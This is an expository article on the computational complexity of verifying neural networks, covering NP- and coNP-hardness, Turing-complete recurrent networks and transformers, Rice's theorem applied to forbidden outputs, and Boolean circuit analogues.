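# The computational complexity of verifying neural networks compared with running them

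## Running a network, checking one run and checking every run

Neural network verification is the task of deciding whether a neural network has a stated property on every input it could receive. Its computational complexity is how the time and memory the task needs grow with the size of the network. The subject draws on formal methods, the study of how to prove programs correct, and on complexity theory, the classification of problems by the resources needed to solve them. A computer can usually run a network on one input in a fraction of a second, but for many kinds of network, nobody knows a method that settles a question about all inputs in reasonable time, and for some kinds no method can exist at all.

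A feedforward network, the simplest kind, is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which is max(0, z). The output of one layer is the input of the next. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two small examples, each with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first has hand-picked weights and computes $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0) + x_2$, which is the larger of the two inputs. The second has the same shape but weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and it is much harder to see what function it computes. It is still easy to run, and its output is 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93).

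Those results suggest that the network approximates the larger of its two inputs. Suppose someone claims that the output is always within 0.25 of the larger input. All three runs fit the claim, as do many others, including (5, 5) and (10, 1). But on (−5, −3) every ReLU unit outputs zero, so the network returns its final constant, 0.07, which differs from the larger input, −3, by 3.07. This single run refutes the claim, which no number of successful runs could have proved.

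The claim about the maximum is a semantic property, meaning that it depends only on the function the network computes, so two networks that give the same output on every input either both have it or both lack it. "Has three hidden units" is not semantic, and can be read directly from the network's description. Some desirable properties are not precise enough to check. Bollig points out that nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would have little need for the network. Robustness (small changes to a picture do not change its label) and fairness (sensitive features do not affect a credit decision) are easier to state exactly.

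### Four tasks

Running a network means computing its output on one input. In a feedforward network each weight is multiplied once, so a network with a billion weights needs about a billion multiplications.

Checking one run means confirming that a claimed output is the network's output on that input. Anyone who has the weights can do this by running the network again, which takes the same amount of computation as the original run. A proof from whoever did the run can reduce the computation needed. Either way, the check covers only that input, so someone who confirms the output 3.049 on (3, 2) learns nothing about the output on (−5, −3).

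Property verification means deciding whether a given network has a semantic property on all inputs in a stated set. This task takes the most computation, and most results in the field concern it.

Building a network that has the property from the start is a different problem, because the builder chooses the design. For example, putting a ReLU unit at the end guarantees that the output is never negative, whatever the other weights are. Bollig's first network likewise comes with a one-line proof that it computes the maximum. A verifier has to handle any network it is given, so a theorem that verification is hard doesn't rule out building one particular network with a proof. However, building such a network doesn't help much with verifying one that somebody else has already trained.

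### Two senses of "verify"

For a large family of problems, verifying an answer seems to be easier than generating one. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but you can quickly check a finished grid by looking along its rows, columns and boxes. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the larger example of searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but a computer can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up only 44,850 pairs. The finished grid and the list of names are certificates, strings that let a checker confirm an answer quickly.

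Verifying a program or a network is something else, although the word is the same. The difference lies in the quantifier:

- Sudoku: *there exists* a grid $y$ such that $y$ obeys the rules.
- Network $N$: *for all* inputs $x$ in the set $X$, the output $N(x)$ is acceptable.

Checking a finished grid means applying the rules once, but checking a finished network still means accounting for every input in $X$. The property fails if there exists an $x$ in $X$ such that $N(x)$ is not acceptable, and any such $x$ is an easily checked certificate of the failure, as (−5, −3) was above. When the property holds, there is in general no known short proof of it.

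The maxim that checking is easier than finding holds in a weak form. Finding a network of a given size with the property means finding an $N$ such that the output is acceptable for all $x$. This puts an existential quantifier in front of the universal one, and in the worst case it is at least as hard as checking a single $N$. Checking need not be easy, though, as people tend to infer from sudoku that it must be.

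Checking every run by trying each input can take impossibly long, even for a small network. If the input is a black-and-white picture of 15 by 20 pixels, or 300 binary values, there are $2^{300}$ possible pictures, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. At a million runs a second, trying them all would take about $6 \times 10^{76}$ years, while the universe is about $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years old. Random testing is feasible but gives weaker assurance. If a million randomly chosen pictures all pass, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three pictures in a million fail. That still allows up to about $6 \times 10^{84}$ failing pictures, and an adversary needs to find only one of them.

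A problem with many cases is not necessarily hard, however. Bollig's second network has infinitely many possible inputs, but it is easy to prove that its output never falls below 0.07, because a ReLU unit never outputs a negative number and the final layer gives all three units positive weights and adds a constant of 0.07. Complexity theorists therefore need more than a count of cases to argue that no such shortcut works for a whole family of networks.

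### Reductions and complexity classes

Their main tool is the reduction, an efficient translation of one problem into another. The usual starting point is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values makes a formula true, where the formula is built from true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT. In the version used here, the formula is an AND of clauses, and each clause is an OR of variables or negated variables. 3SAT is the special case with at most three of these per clause.

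A reduction shows that 3SAT is no easier than SAT. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) uses one that breaks up long clauses with extra variables. To shorten (a OR b OR c OR d), for example, the reduction adds a new variable z and the clauses (NOT a OR z), (NOT b OR z) and (a OR b OR NOT z). These force z to equal "a OR b", so (z OR c OR d) can replace the long clause. The new formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when the old one has, and it is longer only by a constant factor. A fast algorithm for 3SAT would therefore give a fast algorithm for SAT. To show that a new problem is hard, one translates an old hard problem *into* it, though it is easy to get the direction backwards.

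A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. SAT, 3SAT, the Facebook problem and tens of thousands of others are complete for NP, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does, as Fortnow and Gasarch put it.

"Fast" here means in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than $n^k$ for some constant $k$, where $n$ is the size of the input. For a verification problem, the input is the description of the network and the property. The table lists the classes roughly from easiest to hardest.

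| Class | What belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time | What does this feedforward network output on this input, yes or no? |
| NP | Problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that a checker can confirm in polynomial time | Does some assignment make this formula true? |
| coNP | Problems whose no-answers have such certificates | Does every assignment make this formula true? |
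| Sigma-2-P | Problems of the form "there exists y such that for all z", with a polynomial-time test inside | Can one fix half the variables so that the formula is true whatever the other half are? |
| PSPACE | Problems that need only polynomial memory, with no limit on time | Two players take turns setting the variables. Can the first force the formula to be true? |
| EXP | Problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time | Does this program stop within N steps, where N is a number of n digits? |
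| EXPSPACE | Problems that need at most exponential memory | Does this transformer accept any text at all? |
| Undecidable | Problems that no algorithm solves correctly while always halting | Does this program ever stop? |

Sigma-2-P is a class on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP and coNP in which each level adds one more alternation between "there exists" and "for all". The transformer example comes from *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) and concerns a simplified model of the architecture behind current language models. The last row covers stopping, but by Rice's theorem every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is also undecidable for programs in general.

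Showing that a problem belongs to a complexity class only puts an upper limit on its difficulty. Researchers had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime belongs to NP, but in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur found a polynomial-time algorithm for it, as MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts. Evidence that a problem is difficult comes from proving that it is at least as hard as every problem in a class, and that evidence is only as good as the evidence that the class contains difficult problems.

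### Which separations are theorems

The classes nest. Bergsträßer and colleagues give the standard chain, which also includes NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP:

$$\text{P} \subseteq \text{NP} \subseteq \text{PSPACE} \subseteq \text{EXP} \subseteq \text{NEXP} \subseteq \text{EXPSPACE}$$

NP lies inside PSPACE because an algorithm can try every certificate in turn, reusing the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a machine with $s$ bits of memory has only about $2^s$ possible states, and if it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a state and will loop forever.

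Mathematicians have proved that P differs from EXP and that PSPACE differs from EXPSPACE. Both results follow from the hierarchy theorems of the 1960s, which show that a program with much more time or memory can simulate any program with a smaller limit on that program's own text and then give the opposite answer. No program with the smaller limit can therefore match it on every input. Since P differs from EXP, at least one class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXP must be strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which.

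Most researchers believe that P differs from NP, that NP differs from coNP, and that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are all distinct, but none of this has been proved. The second and third assumptions require the first, because if P equalled NP, then coNP and the entire hierarchy would equal P. Every verification problem whose violations have short certificates would then have a polynomial-time algorithm. If NP differs from coNP, then for any coNP-complete verification problem, some true guarantees have no short proof that a fast checker could confirm.

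Hardness results differ in whether they depend on unproven assumptions. Bergsträßer and colleagues call their transformer problem provably intractable because it is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it outside PSPACE and therefore outside P, whatever the answer to P versus NP. Their further claim that the problem takes doubly exponential time needs a standard assumption. An NP-complete or coNP-complete problem is intractable only if P differs from NP.

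### P versus NP in December 2026

That question is still open, as Konstantin Kakaes confirmed in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* on 3 December 2026. AI systems had settled several famous problems that autumn, and the closest result to this one came on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released computer-checked proofs that VP differs from VNP. VP and VNP are algebraic counterparts of P and NP, in which circuits add and multiply numbers instead of combining true and false. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that complexity theorists had seen this result as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

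A proof that VP ≠ VNP does not settle whether P ≠ NP, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, in which case limits on them imply nothing about ordinary computation. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow and Gasarch compare two similar checking tasks. Deciding whether an algebraic circuit in VP computes anything other than the zero polynomial is easy with randomness. A nonzero polynomial of modest degree is nonzero at most points of a large enough range, so a few random tries will almost certainly find such a point. Deciding whether a simple circuit of AND and OR gates ever outputs "true" is NP-complete. The circuit may output "true" on only one input, which random tries are likely to miss.

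Experts disagree about how far off an answer is. Fortnow believes that P differs from NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from people or machines. A proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every neural network with any setting of its weights, and he sees no good way to do that. A reader of his post replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and that proving the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing also required ruling out every possible arrangement. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports Aaronson saying that, for the first time, he feels a proof may not be far away.

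Whether P equals NP might also matter less in practice than it sounds. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP even if the algorithm that proves it is too slow to use, and that P could differ from NP while existing tools still work on the cases people care about.

### Assumptions that failed in 2026

Many theorems about exact running times rest on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP, and several of those assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026. Two of them concerned problems in P. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero, and researchers had long assumed that the obvious $n^2$ steps were essentially necessary. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of $n$ points, and researchers had assumed that this essentially required $n^3$ steps. These assumptions ruled out any reduction in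 the exponents, however small. The algorithms in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which grew out of a proof by an internal Anthropic model, bring the first exponent below 2 and the second below 3.

The exponential time hypothesis was also refuted later the same month. This hypothesis, which dates from 1999, was that every algorithm for 3SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables, for some constant $c > 0$. OpenAI and then Anthropic found algorithms that take $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, which is fewer for large enough $n$. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) explain in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that this also refutes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a bolder claim about longer clauses. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2016) had named the strong version among assumptions that nobody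 could be sure of but that nobody was likely to disprove soon.

The new algorithms do not make 3SAT easy. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3SAT formulas with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables, a threshold far above the number of atoms in the observable universe. The algorithms also do not settle P versus NP, because their running time still grows much faster than any polynomial.

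The effect on verification depends on what each theorem assumes. Proofs that a problem about networks is NP-hard are unaffected. A proof that such a problem takes $2^{cn}$ steps if the exponential time hypothesis holds now has a false premise, though its conclusion may still be true. Brunner and colleagues show how to recover most of these lower bounds, with slightly smaller exponents, from an older, weaker assumption, the satisfiability hypothesis of 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$, and the new algorithms are consistent with it.

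## Networks that can simulate any computer program

Some impossibility results rely on no unproven assumption. They apply to networks that feed their results back in as new input and so can keep computing without a time limit. In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that such a network, with a fixed and finite set of weights, can carry out any computation that a computer program can. So any question that no algorithm can decide for programs in general is also undecidable for these networks.

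### A tape stored in the digits of a number

The Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a program. It has a finite table of rules and a tape of unlimited length, divided into cells that each hold one symbol. At every step the machine reads one cell, and the table determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which internal state it enters next. A kind of system is Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine, some system of that kind computes the same function.

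Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, worked with recurrent networks, in which any unit can feed any other unit, including itself. All the units update together. Leaving aside external input, unit $i$ takes the new value

$$x_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}x_j + c_i\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ clips its argument to the range from 0 to 1. The weights are rational numbers, and simple ones will do. One version of the construction needs only fractions with numerators between −4 and 8 and denominators up to 4.

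The table of rules is the easy part, because networks of on-off units can implement any finite table, as researchers had known since the 1940s. The tape is harder, since the network has a fixed number of units and the tape has no fixed length. Siegelmann and Sontag first cut the tape at the machine's current position, which turns it into two stacks of symbols, one for each side. Moving along the tape then means taking the top symbol off one stack and putting a symbol on the other. They store each stack as a single number. A stack of bits $a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_k$, with $a_1$ on top, becomes

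$$q = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2a_i + 1}{4^i}$$

In base 4, this writes a digit 1 for every bit 0 and a digit 3 for every bit 1, and an empty stack is 0. The stack 1, 0 is therefore 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. The network can do everything it needs with weighted sums and clipping:

- To read the top bit, it computes $4q - 2$ and clips the result. Here that is 13/4 − 2 = 5/4, which clips to 1, so the top bit is 1.
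- To remove the top bit, it computes $4q - 2(\text{top}) - 1$. Here that is 13/4 − 2 − 1 = 1/4, which is the stack 0.
- To add a bit $b$, it computes $q/4 + (2b+1)/4$. Putting the 1 back gives 1/16 + 3/4 = 13/16 again.
- To test whether the stack holds anything, it clips $4q$, which gives 0 for an empty stack and 1 for any other.

Base 4 matters because it leaves a gap between stacks with top bit 0, for which $q$ lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and stacks with top bit 1, for which $q$ is at least 3/4. In ordinary binary, a stack holding only 1 would have the value 0.1, and a stack holding 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 would have the value 0.01111. Such values get arbitrarily close as stacks grow, so a unit with fixed weights could not reliably distinguish them.

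The network still has to choose the right operation at each step, which looks as if it requires multiplying a control bit by a stack value. The computer scientist Jordan Pollack had conjectured that a universal network needs units that multiply. Clipping makes this unnecessary, because for a bit $c$ and a number $q$ between 0 and 1,

$$c \cdot q = \sigma(q + c - 1)$$

If $c$ is 1, the right-hand side is $q$. If $c$ is 0, the sum is at most 0, so clipping makes it 0. The network can therefore compute all four candidates for the next stack (unchanged, 0 added, 1 added, top removed), set three of them to 0, and add the results.

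A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other Turing machine, together with an input, and does what that machine would do. A network that simulates a universal machine is called a universal network. Siegelmann and Sontag described the first one in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991), and it had fewer than 100,000 units. Their 1992 version had 1,058, and Siegelmann reduced the number to 886 in *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks* (1993), a figure that Siegelmann and Sontag repeat in their later journal paper. Of these 886 units, 870 simulate a universal machine with two stacks and 84 states, and 16 handle input and output. The network is also fast, taking one step for each step of the universal machine, plus some time to read the input. Siegelmann thought a more careful construction could be much smaller.

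The proof stores each bit of a stack as two binary digits in a unit's value, and all of these digits must be exact. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so it can hold a stack of about 26 bits. Siegelmann's thesis shows that the network's power depends on the precision of its weights. If the weights are integers, every unit's value is always 0 or 1, and the network is no more powerful than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory. If the weights can be arbitrary real numbers, with infinitely many digits, the network can answer questions that no computer program can, because the digits can encode the answers.

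### Transformers that write out intermediate tokens

A transformer computes the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens in its context window. One pass through its layers performs a limited amount of computation. But a language model adds the new token to the text and runs again, so the text it has written can serve as memory.

Pérez and co-authors gave the proof that many later ones build on, in papers from 2019 and 2021. According to *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026), the proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision and a window that holds the whole input and everything generated so far. After $t$ steps on an input of $n$ tokens, the window holds $n + t$ tokens, and $t$ has no limit.

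Later work has weakened these assumptions. Earlier proofs used hard attention, which uses only the tokens with the highest score. Real models use softmax attention, which spreads its weight over all tokens. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved the result for softmax attention, if the model also receives information about how far apart two tokens are. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction in which the required precision grows very slowly, as the logarithm of the logarithm of the time or memory used.

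*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) keeps both the precision and the number of parameters constant. Its transformer, which needs only one layer with one attention head, simulates a Post machine. A Post machine has a finite table of rules and a queue, and can compute anything a Turing machine can. At each step, it removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds one at the back. The context window serves as the queue, and each token records a queue symbol and a machine state. The attention layer fetches the symbol from the oldest token in the window and the state from the newest. A small ReLU network then looks up the rule and produces the next token, and the oldest token drops out of the window.

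The window in this construction must be about as long as the memory the computation needs, which can be far less than its running time. The simulation uses more tokens than the machine takes steps, because the queue may have to go all the way round before the next relevant symbol reaches the front. The proof uses hard attention and a position encoding that marks the oldest token. This encoding has to change whenever the window gets longer, but all the other parameters stay the same.

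The table compares the assumptions for a computation that takes $T$ steps and $S$ memory cells on an input of length $n$.

| Construction | Precision | Where the memory is | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (Siegelmann) | Grows with the stacks, two binary digits per bit | Values of the units | $T + O(n)$ |
| Transformer (Pérez and co-authors) | Unlimited | Window of $n + t$ tokens | $t$ generated tokens, without limit |
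| Transformer (Li and Wang) | Constant | Window of $O(S)$ tokens | $O(T \cdot S)$ generated tokens |

Li and Wang's theorem also yields a single universal transformer, which takes the program to be simulated as part of its prompt. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) had already described a fixed transformer that computes different functions depending on its prompt, although it needs more precision for longer computations. The existence of such transformers does not mean that training would produce anything like them.

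It is debatable whether these proofs show that transformers are Turing-complete. Cui and colleagues object that the proofs describe a family of models, with a longer window or more precise numbers for longer inputs, whereas a company deploys one model with a fixed window and fixed precision. The objection applies even to Li and Wang's proof, because someone has to set the window length before the run, and in general no algorithm can predict how much memory a program will need. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing-complete, even if it can write as many intermediate tokens as it needs. On long inputs, its position encodings start to repeat and small attention weights round to zero, so it cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length.

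Qiao and colleagues prove that fixed-precision transformers can form Turing-complete agents when given a separate memory and some simple tools. In these agents, the transformers make decisions and carry them out in a loop. Cui and colleagues caution that if one of an agent's tools can run arbitrary Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

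The halting problem is to decide, given a program and an input, whether the program ever stops on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. If some program H always gave the right answer, one could write a program D that takes the text of any program P, uses H to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text, and does the opposite. D would loop forever if H outputs "stops", and stop if H outputs "never stops". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs about it, so H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right.

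Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends this from stopping to every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has the property. The proof turns a decision method for the property into one for the halting problem:

1. Let E be a program that loops forever on every input. Assume that E lacks the property. (If E has it, use the opposite property, since deciding one decides the other.)
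2. Choose a program G that has the property. At least one exists, because some programs have it.
3. Given any program P and input x, write a new program Q. On input y, Q first runs P on x and ignores the result, and then runs G on y.
4. If P stops on x, Q gives the same output as G on every input, so Q has the property. If P never stops on x, Q never gets past its first stage. It then behaves exactly like E and lacks the property.

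Q is easy to write without running P, so an algorithm that decided whether Q has the property would also decide whether P stops on x, which is impossible.

The theorem covers only semantic properties, meaning those determined by the function a program computes. Stopping within five steps on a given input is not a semantic property, because a slower program may compute the same function. Running the program on that input for five steps is enough to check it.

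### A forbidden token

Suppose that a developer wants to know whether a system will ever output a forbidden token, on any prompt. This is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies. A direct construction also shows the difficulty. For any program P and input x, let Q be the program that ignores its prompt, runs P on x without printing anything, and then prints the forbidden token. Q never prints the token exactly when P never stops on x. The constructions above can translate Q into a recurrent network, or into a transformer whose window can grow as needed. The transformer has to write out its intermediate steps, so the forbidden token should be one that those steps never use.

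It is easier to confirm that the system can output the token than that it cannot. If it can, a tester can eventually find a prompt that makes it do so. Trying the prompts one after another may not work, because the first run might never end. Instead, the tester can run the first prompt for one step, then the first two prompts for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. This eventually reaches every step of every run, so it will find a run that outputs the token if one exists, and anyone can confirm the result by repeating that run.

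If the system is safe, the same search runs forever without producing an answer. A million steps without a violation do not rule out a violation in the next million. The tester also cannot calculate in advance how long to wait. If an algorithm could calculate, for any program and input, a number of steps within which the program must stop if it ever stops, running the program for that many steps would solve the halting problem.

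In any reliable system of proof whose proofs a computer can check, some safe programs have no proof of safety. If every safe program had one, a computer could run two searches side by side, one for a violation and one through all possible texts for a valid proof. One search would always succeed, so the computer could decide whether any program is safe, which is impossible. The situation is better for coNP-complete problems, where true guarantees always have proofs, even if some are very long.

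### Recurrent networks whose runs always end

The networks described so far can run forever on one input, but a network is not necessarily easier to verify if every run is certain to end. An example is a recurrent network that reads a text once, one letter per step, then stops and gives a score. A spam filter could work like this, marking an email as spam if its score is at least 1/2.

Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every network of this kind, whether some text scores at least 1/2. This is called the emptiness problem because it amounts to deciding whether the set of accepted texts is empty. The networks in the theorem have ReLU units inside and a final sigmoid unit, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The score is at least 1/2 exactly when the sigmoid's input is at least 0.

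The proof is a reduction from the same problem for probabilistic automata, which was already known to be undecidable. A probabilistic automaton has finitely many states and reads a text letter by letter. Each letter moves it to a state chosen at random with fixed probabilities, and the text's score is the probability of ending in an accepting state. One of Bollig's examples has two states and starts in the accepting one. The letter α leads to the accepting state with probability 1/3, and the letter β swaps the two states. The text α therefore scores 1/3 and αβ scores 2/3, so the answer for this automaton is yes, but no method finds the answer for every automaton.

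To simulate such an automaton, the network keeps the probability of each state in a separate unit. Each letter has its own table of probabilities, but the network has only one table of weights. Bollig solves this problem by copying the states so that only one letter leads into each copy. When the network reads a different letter, the input weights push the sum for that copy to zero or below, and the ReLU unit outputs 0.

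Running one of these networks on a given text takes little computation, at least if the text is short enough for exact arithmetic. But the text can be any length, and longer texts can produce probabilities with more and more digits. As with the forbidden token, a tester who tries all texts in order will find an accepted one if it exists, but may search forever otherwise.

### A small network with no general analysis

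These results show that a network can be hard to analyse even though it has a finite number of parameters. Siegelmann's universal network has 886 units and fewer than 800,000 weights, far fewer than a language model with billions. Yet even with every weight known, no algorithm can decide for every prompt whether this network will ever produce an output, because the prompt can contain any program and any input for it. Nor can an algorithm always decide whether the network will ever produce a particular forbidden output, since the program can be written to produce that output only after some other computation has stopped.

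The weights stay the same, but memory and time are unlimited, because the units' values can acquire more and more digits and the network can keep updating them forever. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that even the question of whether a particular unit ever takes the value 0 is undecidable for their networks, and so is whether a network ever settles into a fixed state from a given starting point. If every unit can only be on or off, the first question becomes decidable, because a network of $N$ units then has at most $2^N$ states.

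By contrast, a feedforward ReLU network has no loop, so each run ends after a fixed number of operations. Even if the network has a billion weights, algorithms exist that can decide precise questions about all its inputs, though they may take far too long to be useful. Whether such algorithms exist for a network depends more on what it can store and how long it can run than on how many parameters it has.

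### One program and all programs

By Rice's theorem, no single procedure gives the right answer for every program, but it is still possible to prove things about particular programs. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" never prints the forbidden token. Likewise, if a developer removes the forbidden token from the list of tokens that a model can output, the model will never output it, however complicated the rest of the model is.

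It is sometimes possible to prove that a program never stops. For example, a program could try all positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and all whole-number exponents $n$ above 2, and stop if it finds that $a^n + b^n = c^n$. Andrew Wiles established that this program runs forever when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it. Running the program could not have established this, however long it ran. A program only a few lines long can therefore be very hard, but not impossible, to analyse.

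A single yes-or-no question cannot be undecidable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. Undecidability applies only to an infinite family of questions, such as one for every program or one for every prompt to the universal network. The problem of answering a question about the universal network for every prompt can therefore be undecidable even though the network's weights are fixed.

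There is still a limit on what people can prove about particular programs. For any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, one can write a program that searches for a contradiction derivable from them. The program never stops, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, those axioms cannot prove this. A stronger set of axioms can, but it cannot prove its own consistency. Programs of this kind are unusual, and Rice's theorem gives no reason to think that a given AI system is one of them.

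A verifier can also avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem by sometimes answering "don't know". A verifier is sound if it never certifies a program that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every program that has it. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is sound and complete for all programs and always stops with an answer. It allows one that is sound and always stops but does not certify some programs that have the property. Developers could use only programs that pass and rewrite those that do not. How useful this is depends on how many worthwhile programs the verifier can certify, which Rice's theorem does not determine.

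### What changes when memory is finite

Physical computers have finite memory, so they are not really Turing machines, and the theorem's main conclusion does not apply to them. By the argument that puts PSPACE inside EXP, a machine with $m$ bits of memory and no new input either stops within $2^m$ steps or loops forever. An algorithm can therefore decide whether the machine ever stops, or ever outputs a forbidden token, by running it for $2^m$ steps. If the machine keeps receiving input from a finite set of symbols, an algorithm can instead explore every state that some sequence of inputs can reach.

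The halting problem and Rice's theorem therefore do not rule out a general decision method for machines with a fixed memory limit. They also give no evidence that such a method must be slow. The method just described is hopeless in practice. If each of the 886 units in Siegelmann's network held a 64-bit number, the network would have 56,704 bits of memory, and the number of possible states would have 17,070 digits. But showing that every method is slow would require a theorem about running time, which the proofs above do not supply.

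The original theorem still applies if memory has no fixed limit. Suppose a developer can always attach more storage to an agent and wants to know whether some amount would let it output the forbidden token. No algorithm can answer this for all agents. A developer could build an agent that simulates a program and outputs the token only if the program stops. A program that stops uses a finite amount of memory, so some amount of storage is enough exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. The question is decidable, however, for any fixed amount of storage.

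## Boolean circuits and the finite versions of Rice's theorem

A Boolean circuit is one of the simplest models of a computation that always ends. It takes $n$ bits as input, passes them through AND, OR and NOT gates without any loops, and outputs one bit. Every semantic property of circuits is decidable, because an algorithm can run the circuit on all $2^n$ inputs and inspect the list of outputs, called the truth table. But this takes exponential time, so the interesting question is which properties an algorithm can decide without going through the whole table.

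Running a circuit on one input takes one step per gate, so evaluating a circuit is in P. Circuit satisfiability, or Circuit-SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a circuit outputs 1 on at least one input. It is in NP because an input that produces a 1 is a certificate. It is also NP-hard because a formula made of AND, OR and NOT is a circuit, so SAT is a special case. Deciding whether a circuit outputs 0 on every input is the complement of Circuit-SAT, so it is coNP-complete.

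### Gates made of ReLU units

A ReLU network can do anything a circuit can. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, then:

- $x$ AND $y$ = ReLU$(x + y - 1)$
- $x$ OR $y$ = $1 -$ ReLU$(1 - x - y)$
- NOT $x$ = $1 - x$

The subtractions from 1 need no extra units, because the next unit can include them in its weighted sum. For example, three units compute the exclusive or (XOR) of $x$ and $y$, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The first two units compute $a$ = ReLU$(x + y - 1)$ and $b$ = ReLU$(1 - x - y)$, and the third computes ReLU$(1 - a - b)$. When exactly one input is 1, $a$ and $b$ are both 0, so the output is 1. When both inputs are 1, $a$ is 1, and when both are 0, $b$ is 1, so the output is 0.

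Replacing every gate like this turns a circuit into a feedforward network. Extra units can copy a value forward to a later layer, since ReLU$(x) = x$ when $x$ is 0 or 1. The network is only polynomially larger than the circuit, and all its weights and constants are −1, 0 or 1. Deciding whether a network outputs 1 on some input of zeros and ones is therefore NP-complete, and deciding whether it outputs 0 on all of them is coNP-complete. Trying every input, such as all $2^{300}$ black-and-white pictures, answers both questions, but no polynomial-time algorithm can answer either one for every network unless P equals NP. If inputs can be any real numbers, the units can also output values between 0 and 1, and the reduction has to handle those.

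### Some properties are easy

Not every semantic property that some circuits have and others lack is NP-hard to decide, so a finite version of Rice's theorem cannot cover all such properties. For example, running a circuit twice is enough to decide whether it gives the same output on all zeros as on all ones.

Rice's proof does not carry over to circuits because it relies on a program that may never finish its first stage. The closest imitation takes a circuit $C$ being tested for satisfiability and a circuit $G$ that has the property, and builds a circuit that outputs $C(x)$ AND $G(y)$. If $C$ never outputs 1, neither does the combined circuit. If $C$ outputs 1 on some inputs, the combined circuit agrees with $G$ for those values of $x$ and outputs 0 for the rest. This is a different function from $G$, so it may lack the property.

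A finite version of Rice's theorem therefore has to exclude the easy properties, for example by considering only properties that depend on the whole truth table.

### Counting properties

A counting property depends only on the number of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1. "Never outputs 1" and "outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs" are both counting properties. In *Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Complexity Theory*, Borchert and Stephan (1996) proved that every non-trivial counting property is UP-hard.

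UP is the class of problems in NP for which some checker accepts exactly one certificate for every yes-answer. An example is whether a given number has a prime factor below a given limit. The certificate is the full list of the number's prime factors in increasing order, and each number has only one such list. A fast way to decide any non-trivial counting property would therefore give a fast way to factor numbers. UP contains P but is not known to be larger. Hemaspaandra, Juvekar and colleagues (2021), in *Gaps, Ambiguity, and Establishing Complexity-Class Containments via Iterative Constant-Setting*, note that it is larger exactly if one-to-one one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute, but no polynomial-time algorithm always recovers the input from the output.

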